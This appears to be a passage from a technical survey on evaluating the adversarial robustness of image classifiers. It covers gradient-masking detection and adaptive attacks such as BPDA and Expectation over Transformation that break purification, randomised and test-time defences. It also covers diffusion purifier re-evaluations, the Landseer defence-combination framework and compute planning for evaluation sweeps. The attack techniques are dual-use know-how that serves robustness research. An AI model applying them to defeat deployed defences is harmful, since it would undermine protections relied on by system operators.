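If class centres are 10 units apart on average and images lie 3 units from their own centre, the index is 0.7. On ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, it ranked 42 of the 45 pairs in the same order as AutoAttack. The agreement is good, but all ten are defended models with robust accuracy between 43% and 71%, and none is a known case of masking. The index also uses only unmodified images, so a model could separate them well and still be easy to fool. According to the paper, RDI is untested on transformers.

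Auto-ART reports masking when at least two of three signals are present. The first is an average loss gradient size above 0.1, which misses the model with multiplied scores described earlier because its gradient is exactly zero. The second is a difference of more than 0.15 between white-box and black-box results, and the third is sensitivity of the gradient to noise. A gradient that is zero everywhere probably isn't sensitive to noise either, so the white-box comparison might be the only signal present for this model, and Auto-ART would then not report masking.

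Auto-ART detected masking in 11 of the 12 configurations known to have it (92%). The threshold of 0.1 was chosen to reach that rate on the same 12, so the figure doesn't show how well the detector would work on new models. Among the ten RobustBench models, the detector flagged the two with the lowest robust accuracy, but the flags may only mean that these models are weak.

The paper reports that screening takes about 12 seconds and AutoAttack takes 360, which makes screening 30 times faster. But its runtime table lists about 15 seconds for screening and 5,420 for AutoAttack on the largest model, which would make screening more than 360 times faster. The full pipeline took 863 seconds on that model, about a sixth of AutoAttack's time, but its standard settings run a different set of attacks and include no black-box attack such as Square Attack.

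Auto-ART is therefore best used to decide which cells to examine first and to run several norms with little extra work. Published results still need AutoAttack or an attack at least as strong. The tool's "adaptive" selection only chooses among existing attacks, so someone still has to work out how to get round any inference defence.

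## Adding inference defences, alone and in combination

Researchers can add an inference defence to a trained network without retraining it, so it is easy to include in a grid. Its effect is hard to measure, however, because the defence changes how an attack computes its gradients. Many inference defences have looked strong in their developers' tests, then lost half or more of their robust accuracy against attacks built specifically for them.

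### The main types

Input purification alters each input before it reaches the classifier, for example with JPEG compression. A diffusion purifier is a more elaborate method that adds random noise to the image to drown out the attacker's changes, then removes the noise in many small steps, using a network trained on natural images.

Randomised defences add noise or pick a random transformation for every input, so the attacker can't predict the exact computation. Diffusion purifiers are also random, which is much of the reason they are hard to test.

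Detection uses a second model to flag inputs that look altered, which the system can then reject. An attacker has to get past both models, but Carlini and Wagner reported in 2017 that they had bypassed ten detection methods. A sweep that includes a detector should count rejected clean images as errors, because otherwise a detector that rejects everything would look perfectly robust.

Test-time adaptation adjusts the model instead of the input. For each new image, it changes some of the network's weights or activations, usually by running a short optimisation.

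### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates these defences

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero and PGD never updates the input. But an attacker with a budget of 8 levels can raise the value from 100 to 106, which rounds to 112. This shifts the classifier's input by 16 levels, twice the budget. The rounding therefore makes the model easier to fool, even though the standard attack fails.

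Real defences behave the same way. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, tested image compressors as purifiers in front of an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet. With Hyperprior, a neural compressor, accuracy was 78.7% on clean images and 78.8% under white-box PGD at 4/255. The attack performed about the same when they replaced the compressor's gradient with random numbers, so the real gradient had carried no useful information. When they estimated the gradient a different way, accuracy fell to 0.98%.

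Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, describe a defence that could not have worked. It moves each image towards whatever label the classifier already prefers. This almost never changes the label, but it makes the model extremely confident, which flattens the loss whose gradients most attacks follow. The defence's developers reported 79.2% robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues attacked the model with RayS, which uses only the predicted label, and measured 66.6% both with and without the defence.

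The standard AutoAttack software can also make a defence look stronger than it is. When AutoAttack fails to fool a model on an image, it returns the original image. A common shortcut is to run AutoAttack on the undefended model and test the defended model on the results, but if the undefended model is already robust, most of those images are clean. Croce and colleagues found this problem in tests of SODEF, which adds a layer designed to settle into a stable state. The shortcut gave a robust accuracy of 60.9%, 7 points above the 53.9% of the network without SODEF. Passing on the altered images even where the attack had failed gave 52.2%, slightly below the accuracy without SODEF.

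### How to build an adaptive attack

An adaptive attack treats the defence and the classifier as one model. If the defence is $g$ and the classifier is $f$, the attacker needs the gradient of $f(g(x))$ with respect to the original input $x$. Many defences consist of differentiable operations, so standard software can compute this gradient directly.

**Steps without a usable gradient.** Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence on the way forward and a differentiable substitute on the way back. The simplest substitute is the identity, which treats the defence as if it returned its input unchanged:

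$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\,\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

In the rounding example, the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at 96 and applies it to the unrounded value of 100. If the gradient is positive, three steps of 2 levels raise the value to 106, which rounds to 112. A small network trained to imitate the defence is a better substitute than the identity. Räber and colleagues used one to break Hyperprior, which still had 10.9% accuracy when attacked with the identity.

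The identity function is a poor substitute for a defence with many iterations, because the final image may be far from the original. Croce and colleagues studied a purifier that adjusts each image over several steps so that differently augmented copies give the same output. They attacked it by averaging the gradients from the intermediate images, which pushed every stage towards a wrong answer. This reduced accuracy from the reported 51.0% to 3.7%.

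**Randomness.** If $T(x)$ is a random purification of $x$, the attacker aims at the average output, and estimates its gradient from $H$ random draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[f(T(x))\right] \approx \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \nabla_x f(T_h(x))$$

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over several random draws of the defence. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is positive in 12 of 20 draws and negative in 8, with the same magnitude each time. The average is correctly positive, while an attack that used a single draw would move the pixel the wrong way 40% of the time. Averaging takes a lot of compute, since a typical setting of 200 steps and 20 draws needs 4,000 forward and backward passes per image, four times the limit in AttackBench.

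**Memory.** Computing the gradient through a long diffusion process normally requires storing every intermediate calculation. Gradient checkpointing stores only the intermediate images and recomputes the steps one at a time during the backward pass. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) uses checkpointing to compute exact gradients with memory that does not grow with the number of purification steps, but this requires extra computation.

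Croce and colleagues also recommend testing a defence on adversarial images made against the undefended model or other robust models, and with black-box attacks that use only scores or labels. They suggest fixing the random seed to measure how much of a defence's robustness comes from randomness. For a purifier that relies on random augmentations, accuracy was 58.4% with randomness and 56.4% without it, so randomness contributed little.

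### Nine test-time defences, before and after

Croce and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences that run an optimisation or other iterative procedure during inference. They tested eight on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and the ninth, which corrects activations, at 2/255.

| Defence | Inference time | Reported | Re-evaluated | Same network, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF (stable layer) | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
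| Correcting activations layer by layer | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Raising the loss for all classes at once | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Moving towards the preferred label | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Purifying with a consistency loss | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Purifying with a jointly trained network | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| AID-purifier (uses a detector) | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
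| Reversing attacks with a contrastive loss | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| ADP (purifying with a generative model) | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The 34.5% in the second row is what Croce and colleagues measured when they repeated the original test. The defence's developers had reported 50%.

All nine robustness figures fell, and four defences left the network less robust than it had been alone. Those four had all been added to networks that were already adversarially trained. ADP gave the largest real gain, from 0% to 33.7%, but Rebuffi and colleagues reached 60% in 2021 with adversarial training alone, which adds nothing to inference time.

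AID-purifier shows how a detector-based defence can look stronger than it is. It trains a model to tell altered images from clean ones, then changes each input until that model classifies it as clean. On SVHN, the undefended network had 10.5% accuracy under attack. The defended network had 62.0% on attack images built against the undefended one, but 29.1% when the whole pipeline was attacked directly. The defence still helps, though Croce and colleagues point out that ordinary adversarial training gets above 40% on SVHN.

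The most effective attack differed from one defence to the next. The components of these attacks already existed, but each defence needed its own combination. Even a good adaptive attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, later computed SODEF's gradients directly and lowered its accuracy from 52.2% to 49.3%. They got 33.5% for ADP, almost the same as the earlier figure.

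### Diffusion purification

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier, and reported 70.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The paper took DiffPure's resistance to the gradient-free Square Attack as evidence that hidden gradients did not explain its robustness. The paper's gradient-based attacks used the adjoint method, which saves memory by reconstructing the gradient with a numerical solver.

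Lee and Kim replaced the solver with a shortened version of the denoising process that ordinary software can differentiate, and averaged the gradient over 20 draws. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to 46.8%. AutoAttack with the same kind of gradient left it at 63.6%, so the standard test would have overstated DiffPure's robustness by almost 17 points. A related purifier, GDMP, fell from 75.6% to 24.1%.

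Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, then found errors in the attack code itself. In one case, rounding in a widely used library meant that the backward calculation could use slightly different time steps from the forward one. They also found that several earlier tests averaged over too few draws. With these problems fixed, they re-tested DiffPure, as did Du and colleagues independently with their own code:

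| Evaluation of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | How the test scores each image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, solver gradients | One purification | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim, shortened process | One purification | 46.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues, exact gradients | One purification | 48.1% |
| Du and colleagues, exact gradients | One purification | 45.7% |
| Du and colleagues, exact gradients | Average of 50 purifications | 42.8% |
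| Kassis and colleagues, exact gradients | Majority vote of 10 | 39.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues, exact gradients | Any failure in 10 counts | 17.2% |

The last two rows use a larger classifier, and each team chose its own test images. Even so, three teams that scored a single purification got results within three points of one another, which is good evidence that the original figure was about 25 points too high.

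#### Scoring a random defence

The rest of the table differs mainly in scoring, and each scoring method validly measures something different. Suppose a purifier handles an attacked image correctly 90% of the time. A test with one purification will usually count that image as robust. If the attacker can submit the image ten times, the chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. A majority vote over ten purifications would be right almost every time.

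Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that scoring one purification per input understates the risk from attackers who resubmit it. The number of purifications scored should depend on how many attempts the scenario allows. For example, a login system might lock out a user after ten attempts, but a spammer can keep resending a message indefinitely.

The strictest score can also understate a defence's robustness. Kassis and colleagues check ten purifications at every attack step and stop at the first failure, so an image may face up to 1,000 draws over 100 steps. A purifier that fails at random on 0.5% of draws would have a 99% chance of failing at least once. Du and colleagues warn that counting the first failure during an attack can overstate the attack's success. They instead save the attacked image and score it on many new purifications. This is the better default for a sweep,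 partly because a researcher can rescore saved images under another rule without repeating the attack. *Auto-ART* proposes at least 50 draws as a standard.

Averaging over more purifications can weaken the defence. Under Du and colleagues' attack, accuracy was lower with 50 purifications than with one, because the wrong answer had become more likely than the right one on many attacked images. If 60% of purifications lead to a wrong label, a single purification is still right 40% of the time, but a vote over 50 is rarely right.

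#### What remains of diffusion purifiers

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) concludes that purification defences rely on randomness to evade the attack and don't really remove the attacker's changes. Kassis and colleagues reach a compatible theoretical result, that an attack with correct gradients changes what the diffusion model generates, so the purifier itself produces images that the classifier gets wrong.

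They also built an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which random noise masks less easily. It replaces the usual norm with a limit on perceptual similarity, so its results aren't comparable with those at 8/255. Under majority voting, it left DiffPure and GDMP with at most 3.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet.

Newer purifiers have much better reported results. *TARO* (2026) reports 90.1% for its own method under the same smooth attack, which reduces standard purifiers to 0.0%. That figure may hold up, but a similar one for MimicDiffusion did not. MimicDiffusion generates a new image from pure noise, using the input only as a guide, and its originally reported score on CIFAR-10 was 92.7%. Its gradient passes entirely through the guidance, which requires second derivatives that common software switches off by default, so the original attack had no meaningful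 gradient. Kassis and colleagues restored the gradient and measured 25.8% under majority voting. Until independent researchers have attacked TARO, a sweep should treat 90.1% as an upper bound.

### Compression, and how to report fixed and adaptive results

Räber and colleagues' tests of compression are a good model for a grid because they report several levels of attacker knowledge side by side. These are their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 4/255, with ten attack steps. ELIC and CRDR are neural compressors, and CRDR has a setting, called realism, for how much plausible detail it fills in.

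| Purifier | Clean | Attacker unaware of the defence | White-box PGD | Lowest of all attacks | Attack that gave the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 48.8% | 78.8% | 1.0% | Trained imitation |
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 8.7% | 5.2% | Trained imitation |
| ELIC | 60.0% | 58.8% | 16.4% | 16.4% | White-box PGD |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.9% | 16.3% | 16.3% | White-box PGD |
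| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 59.8% | 35.9% | 34.5% | Gradients from another realism setting |

JPEG does best against an unaware attacker, Hyperprior under white-box PGD, and high-realism CRDR when the attacker adapts. Hyperprior drops to last against the adaptive attacker.

Räber and colleagues conclude that realistic reconstructions make a compressor truly harder to attack, but their longer runs support a weaker version of this claim. When they raised PGD from 10 steps to 400, accuracy under attack fell from 36.1% to 19.2% for high-realism CRDR and from 16.2% to 7.7% for low-realism CRDR. Realism still helps, even allowing for the difference in clean accuracy. But high-realism CRDR's accuracy at 10 steps was nearly double its accuracy at 400, and their claim that CRDR is about as robust as diffusion purifiers rests on ten-step attacks.

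#### The case for a fixed protocol

The results of adaptive attacks depend on who designs them, which is a serious drawback. If one team spends a month attacking defence A and an afternoon attacking defence B, B may look better for that reason alone. A fixed attack treats every entry alike and lets researchers compare results across years. Croce and colleagues accept that standard tests are useful for tracking progress, and RobustBench protects its rankings by excluding randomised defences and those that optimise during inference.

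A sweep over inference defences can't use that solution, because it would exclude the factor under study. Using the same attack on every defence doesn't help either if that attack fails for reasons unrelated to robustness. The results would be comparable, but a ranking with Hyperprior at the top would still be wrong.

Reporting both results solves most of the problem. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) compares its new purifier with adversarial training under AutoAttack, and tests the purifier itself with a separate PGD attack that uses exact gradients and 20 draws. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports a similar pair of results for images of web pages shown to AI agents. JPEG compression had 40.0% robust accuracy against an attacker who didn't know about it and 8.3% against one who did. For random noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%. The higher figures alone would overstate how well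 either defence works against an attacker who knows about it.

Every cell in the fixed column must use the same attack with the same settings, including the cells with no defence. The adaptive column must include that attack and be scored image by image, as with any ensemble of attacks, so that its figure can never be higher than the fixed one. Räber and colleagues instead used the lowest average across attacks, so their adaptive figures are probably slightly too high.

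Alongside the adaptive figure, the researcher should record which attack did best, how many variants they tried and how long the work took. Spending equal time on each defence is a reasonable default, as it was for tuning architectures. If someone later finds a better attack, only the adaptive column changes, so the fixed column stays comparable with earlier work.

Conclusions about which defence is best should come from the adaptive column. A large gap between the two columns is strong evidence that the defence was masking its gradients, but a small gap is weaker evidence of robustness because it may only mean that nobody has thought of the right attack.

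### Combining an inference defence with robust training

So far, the gains from purification and adversarial training mostly haven't added up when researchers put a purifier in front of an adversarially trained network. Besides the four networks that Croce and colleagues found weakened, all of the top 11 RobustBench models lost accuracy when Räber and colleagues placed high-realism CRDR in front of them. Adversarial training has already made these networks less sensitive to small changes, while the purifier still removes detail that the classifier needs or invents new detail.

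The grid should therefore cross inference defences with training methods, instead of testing each defence on a standard network and assuming the result carries over. It also needs an adaptive attack on each combined pipeline, because an attack built for a purifier with a standard classifier may do poorly against the same purifier with a robust one.

### Landseer: testing combinations systematically

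Deployed models often need protection against more than altered inputs. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for combining defences against evasion (the attacks discussed so far), poisoned training data, private data leaks, model theft, and unfair or unexplained decisions. Most of its tools are not inference defences, but it is the most systematic attempt yet to combine defences at every stage of a model's life.

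Landseer sorts defences into four stages. Pre-training tools take a dataset and return a modified dataset. During-training tools take a dataset and an architecture and return a trained model. Post-training tools modify a finished model, for instance by pruning it. Deployment tools work on inputs, outputs or internal activations while the model is in use.

Defences can fail to combine if they lack structural or qualitative composability. *Structural composability* means that a tool can run in the pipeline, with inputs and outputs that fit the tools before and after it. For example, one outlier detector returned a list of zeros and ones, so Sharma and colleagues had to add a step that used the list to produce a filtered dataset. *Qualitative composability* means that the tools can work together without significantly harming accuracy or each other's protection.

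#### From 35 defences to 11

Structural problems removed most of the candidates before any combination ran:

| Step | Defences left | What removed the others |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyed in the literature | 35 | |
| Public code exists | 24 | 11 had none |
| Works on images | 20 | 4 handled only tables of data |
| Runs and replicates | 14 | 6 had bugs that could not be repaired |
| Integrated into Landseer | 11 | Not fully explained |

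Sharma and colleagues counted a defence as reproduced if its result came within 3% of the published one, and they allowed small repairs such as updating old software packages. Of the original 35 defences, 40% passed. The most common reason for failure was missing code, which ruled out almost a third of the defences. An earlier study of machine-learning papers at security conferences had found a reproduction rate of about 20%.

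The survey lists two adversarial training methods, including that of Mądry and colleagues, as reproducible but built on a framework incompatible with the other tools. A grid limited to tools that run together may therefore leave out the most obvious baseline. Sharma and colleagues recommend that researchers publish a ready-to-run container with their code, and Landseer puts each tool in its own container so that the tools' software requirements don't clash.

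#### Reusing shared steps

The 11 tools produce more than 700 combinations, counting different orders. Many combinations begin with the same steps. For example, a grid with two ways of preparing the data, three training methods and four post-training tools has 24 combinations of three steps each, or 72 tasks if each combination runs separately. If combinations share their common steps, the grid needs 2 data preparations, 6 training runs and 24 post-training runs, or 32 tasks. Most of the compute saved is in training, which drops from 24 runs to 6.

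Landseer automates this by giving every task an identifier computed from the tool, its settings and its input files. Before running a task, the scheduler looks for a stored result with the same identifier. Each machine keeps its own results on disk, and a shared store makes them available to the others. If somebody changes a setting early in the pipeline, the identifiers of all later steps change, so the system can't reuse an outdated result.

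Reusing trained networks works particularly well for inference defences. Crossing 48 trained networks with five inference defences and a no-defence setting gives 288 cells from only 48 training runs. The six cells for each network share the quirks of a single training run, so comparisons between defences are cleaner, but the six results are not independent evidence about the training method. Landseer can address this by repeating whole pipelines with new random seeds.

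#### Finding which tool causes a problem

With 700 combinations, a drop in robust accuracy could have many causes, so Landseer compares each combination with the same combination minus one tool. If pruning alone gives 50% robust accuracy and outlier removal followed by pruning gives 42%, then adding outlier removal caused the 8-point drop. If a larger combination containing both tools shows the same drop, Landseer traces it to the smallest combination where it appears, here the pair.

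Changes below 2% count as negligible, those from 2% to 5% as moderate, and those above 5% as severe. Improvements count as interference too. Some "moderate" effects may be noise, because Sharma and colleagues treat deviations of up to 3% as ordinary variation between runs.

Landseer uses three labels for the effects it finds. *Pairwise* interference occurs between exactly two tools. *Ordering* interference appears only when tools run in a particular order. *Global* interference means that a tool affects the others whenever it is present.

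#### What the combinations showed

Sharma and colleagues first compared their results for 15 pairs of defences with earlier research. Eight pairs conflicted and seven did not. For instance, adversarial training conflicted with watermarks, hidden marks that let an owner prove a model is theirs. Thirteen results matched at least one earlier finding. Three contradicted earlier work, often because the earlier study had used different tools or had predicted the outcome without running an experiment.

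Results also varied with the stage at which the second defence was applied. Removing outliers from the data before training with TRADES improved both outlier detection and robust accuracy by more than 5%. Pruning the network after training, which is also a defence against poisoned data, conflicted with TRADES. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to the stage, but the two defences also use different methods, so the difference could come from either.

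The order of tools within a stage sometimes mattered. Removing outliers before adding the watermark worked better than the reverse, but only when the pipeline also included adversarial training or pruning. A likely explanation is that the outlier filter flags watermarked images as outliers. The watermark altered 10% of the training images and the filter was set for 10% contamination, so running the filter second could have removed many of the marked images.

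Tools used before or during training interfered in more than 95% of their combinations, while tools used after training combined more easily. The order of the pipeline partly explains this, since a change to the data or the training affects everything that follows.

In the result closest to a robustness sweep, TRADES followed by MagNet gave more than 5% higher robust accuracy than either alone. MagNet is a 2017 defence that passes inputs through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds them. The gain conflicts with what Croce and colleagues and Räber and colleagues found for purifiers on robust networks. Landseer's robust accuracy doesn't settle the question, because Sharma and colleagues don't name the attack used to measure it. If the attack ignored the autoencoder, or failed to get useful gradients through it, the gain could be illusory, as in the re-evaluations above.

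In combinations of six tools, adding an ownership check or an explanation tool raised robust accuracy by more than 5%. Neither tool normally changes a model's predictions, so variation between runs or a fault in the evaluation seems more likely than a real benefit.

All of these results come from one dataset, CIFAR-10, and one small network, ResNet-20. Sharma and colleagues ran each defence with one group of settings and kept each tool's original optimiser, so an apparent conflict between two defences may come from their training recipes. They leave tuning the defence settings to future work.

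Landseer's method is more useful for a robustness sweep than its findings. A researcher can copy the stored steps and the comparison with one tool removed, provided that every combination is also tested against an adaptive attack. Testing different orders enlarges the grid quickly. Three purifiers, such as JPEG compression, added noise and resizing, can be combined in 8 ways, including none, if order doesn't matter, but in 16 if it does. A sensible compromise is to run the 8 sets in one fixed order, then try other orders only for the best sets.

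## Sizing the grid and its cost

Every factor in a sweep multiplies the number of runs, so a few reasonable additions can make a grid too large for the available compute. Before training anything, the researcher should estimate how much compute the whole grid needs and which factors account for most of it.

### The cost of one grid

Suppose a sweep covers 4 architectures, 3 augmentations and 2 datasets, and trains every combination with 3 random seeds to measure how much results vary between runs. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 72 trained models. Testing each model against 5 attacks at 3 budgets under 3 inference settings, one of them without a defence, takes 45 attack runs per model, or 3,240 in all.

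Let $M$ be the number of models, $t$ the GPU-hours needed to train one, $R$ the number of attack runs per model and $e$ the GPU-hours per attack run. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor.) The total cost is

$$C = M\,(t + R\,e)$$

If training takes 20 GPU-hours and an attack run takes 0.5, the grid costs 72 × (20 + 22.5) = 3,060 GPU-hours, with 1,440 for training and 1,620 for attacks. Eight GPUs running day and night would need 16 days. Extending the grid adds very different amounts depending on the factor:

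| Addition | New models | New attack runs | Extra GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack | 0 | 648 | 324 |
| One budget, or one inference defence | 0 | 1,080 | 540 |
| One architecture | 18 | 810 | 765 |
| One augmentation, or one seed | 24 | 1,080 | 1,020 |
| One dataset | 36 | 1,620 | 1,530 |

These figures assume that the sweep stores each trained model and reuses it for all 45 attack runs, as Sharma and colleagues do in Landseer. Retraining for every run would take 66,420 GPU-hours.

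The two assumed times vary a lot, so it is worth timing one training run and one attack run first. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty adversarial training methods on small networks. Training with PGD took about 1.9 GPU-hours on CIFAR-10 and 7.9 on Tiny ImageNet. At 1.9 hours per model, training would take only 8% of the worked grid's GPU time, and any large saving would have to come from the attacks. By contrast, Wang notes that a leading CIFAR-10 model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. A GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 2,800 hours for that one model, nearly as long as the whole grid.

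Attacks also differ in how long they take to run. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) timed AutoAttack on an unusual type of classifier that runs an optimisation for every input. The first of AutoAttack's four attacks took 10 seconds per image, and all four together took 427 seconds, about half of which was Square Attack.

Randomised defences can use the most compute in a grid, because averaging the gradient over 20 random draws makes an attack take about 20 times as long. If one of the two defences in the worked grid needs this averaging, its 1,080 attack runs take 10 GPU-hours each, and the total rises from 3,060 to 13,320 GPU-hours. It would be better to test that defence on fewer images, or only in front of the best few models.

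### Why adversarial training takes so much longer

Ordinary training makes one forward and one backward pass through the network for each batch of images, then updates the weights. Adversarial training with $K$ attack steps first makes $K$ pairs of passes to alter the images, then one more pair for the update. It therefore takes about $K + 1$ times as long, or 11 times for a ten-step attack. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* gives a figure of roughly ten times. The time spent on loading data and similar work doesn't grow with $K$, so the measured ratio may be lower.

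Undefended baselines therefore need little training. If ten-step adversarial training takes 20 GPU-hours, standard training takes about 1.8, and training a baseline for all 72 cells takes about 131. These models fail under almost any strong attack, so one attack run per model is enough unless the grid also tests inference defences on them.

### Running the grid in stages

A staged design tests many configurations using little compute, then runs the full set of experiments only on the best. In the worked grid, stage one could train the 12 combinations of architecture and augmentation on one dataset with one seed, and run one attack on each. That would take 12 × 20.5 = 246 GPU-hours.

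Stage two tests the best 3 combinations on both datasets with all three seeds, using all 45 attack runs for each model. This requires 18 models, of which 3 already exist, so training the other 15 takes 15 × 20 = 300 GPU-hours. The 810 attack runs take another 405, bringing stage two to 705 GPU-hours. The whole design takes 951 GPU-hours, less than a third of the time the full grid would take.

The saving depends on the stage-one ranking also holding on the second dataset, under the other attacks and budgets, and with an inference defence, because the nine rejected combinations are never tested in those conditions. A combination that ranked fifth without a defence might have ranked first with a purifier, and the staged design would not reveal this. This is a real risk, since purifiers have often helped ordinary networks and harmed robust ones. The three remaining combinations may also share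 an architecture, which would prevent stage two from comparing architectures. Choosing the best augmentation for each of the top three architectures avoids that problem.

Using a single seed risks picking the wrong winners. If two combinations truly differ by 0.5 points and each result has a standard deviation of 0.3 points across seeds, the worse one will come out ahead about 12% of the time. The steadier methods in Pan and Yao's tests varied by roughly 0.3 points, and others varied by several points.

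The best use of extra compute is probably to run stage one on both datasets. Stage one would then take 492 GPU-hours and stage two 645, or 1,137 in total. The extra 186 GPU-hours would let the researcher check whether the ranking depends on the dataset before dropping anything.

Cinà and colleagues staged the tests in AttackBench, leaving some implementations that had done poorly on CIFAR-10 out of the ImageNet tests. This cut the ImageNet runs from 408 to 140, but it risked excluding attacks that were weak on CIFAR-10 and strong on ImageNet. EAD, which they kept, scored 70% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ1 and 90.7% on ImageNet. Some of the attacks they dropped might have improved as much.

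### Fewer budgets, images and attack steps

Minimum-norm attacks remove the budget factor, because one run covers every budget. If all five attacks in the worked grid were of this type and still took half an hour per run, the attack runs would fall from 3,240 to 1,080 and the total compute from 3,060 to 1,980 GPU-hours. The real saving may be smaller, because a minimum-norm attack has to keep searching for a smaller change after it fools the model on an image, whereas a fixed-budget attack can stop there.

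*Adversarial Frontiers* describes a way to choose how much compute such an evaluation uses. It starts with a pool of minimum-norm attacks and a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes through the model per image. A simple algorithm then repeatedly gives more passes to the attack with the largest improvement per extra pass. Some attacks receive only 100 or 200 passes. The attack sets for higher limits extend those for lower ones, so a researcher can begin with 4,000 passes and continue later.

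AutoAttack uses up to 7,566 passes per image at one budget, or about 22,700 at three. On 13 models not used to design the sets, the 12,000-pass version matched or beat AutoAttack across the whole range of budgets for all 13 models under ℓ1, 12 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞. With 4,000 passes, it did so for only 8 models under ℓ1. The comparison is approximate, because the researchers estimated AutoAttack's curve from results at ten budgets.

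A faster attack is another option. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tested an attack called BETA on top RobustBench models. BETA was 5.11 times faster than AutoAttack on average and gave similar robustness estimates. But those models resist attack without hidden gradients, so the result is weak evidence about models whose gradients are hidden.

#### Test subsets

Attacking fewer images reduces the cost in proportion but makes the measurement less precise. If a model's robust accuracy is $p$ and the test uses $n$ images, the standard error is

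$$\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% robust accuracy, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 test images, 1.0 with 2,500 and 1.6 with 1,000. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* used at most 1,000 test images per dataset. Comparisons between models are usually more precise than these standard errors imply if every model is tested on the same images, because models tend to fail on the same difficult ones.

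To save compute, Wang used a quarter of the CIFAR test images, cut the attack from 100 steps to 40 and left out FAB. The first two changes reduce the work for APGD to a tenth. Robust accuracy was about 0.5 points higher than on RobustBench. For example, the leaderboard's top CIFAR-10 model scored 74.1% in Wang's test and 73.71% on RobustBench.

The weaker attack leaves comparisons between models unaffected only if it inflates every score equally. Wang argues that comparisons are unaffected because every model had the same test, but that doesn't guarantee equal inflation. Wang's method improved two CIFAR-100 models by 0.4 and 0.8 points, about as much as the weaker attack inflated scores, so these gains need confirming with the full test. The 5.6-point gain on one CIFAR-10 model is much less likely to come from the weaker attack. Subsets and short attacks are therefore best for choosing the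 most promising models, which should then be tested with the full attack on all the images.

### Cheaper training and early stopping

Single-step adversarial training uses one attack step per batch instead of about ten. Pan and Yao trained each method three times, and these are four of their results, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Training method | CIFAR-10: GPU-hours | CIFAR-10: AutoAttack accuracy | Tiny ImageNet: GPU-hours | Tiny ImageNet: AutoAttack accuracy |
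|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic single-step | 0.6 | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 2.3 | 14.9% ± 3.8 |
| Single-step with random start | 0.5 | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 2.3 | 16.3% ± 0.7 |
| LIET (single-step, hides label information) | 0.7 | 50.0% ± 0.2 | 3.2 | 19.9% ± 0.1 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 2.0 | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 7.9 | 19.8% ± 0.2 |

LIET comes within half a point of PGD in 40% of the time or less. Pan and Yao, who helped develop LIET, conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. These methods do surpass plain PGD, which reached 44.3% on CIFAR-10. PGD with weight averaging is the fairer comparison because the single-step methods also used averaging. They do slightly worse than this version on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and match it on Tiny ImageNet.

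The main risk of single-step training is catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy suddenly drops to near zero while clean accuracy stays high. One method, ELLE, averaged 32.5% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25.3. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce those figures. In a pilot with one seed, such a collapse could make a good configuration look ineffective.

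It is also unclear whether single-step training ranks architectures in the same order as PGD training. Pan and Yao's benchmark can't show this because it uses one architecture per dataset. Peng and colleagues relied on single-step training to screen designs for RobArch.

Single-step training saves little compute in the staged design. If each run takes 8 GPU-hours instead of 20, stage one falls from 246 GPU-hours to 102. But the three winners then need retraining with PGD, which raises stage two from 705 to 765, so the total falls only from 951 to 867. The researcher could instead run the single-step pilot on both datasets, which would double the number of stage-one results and bring the total to 969, close to the original 951.

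#### Shorter training

Training for fewer epochs can substantially change how configurations rank. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, the three best configurations after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning ranked 57th, 43rd and 67th out of 80 when fine-tuned for five. Training only the final layer, the study's other lower-compute substitute for full fine-tuning, was more reliable.

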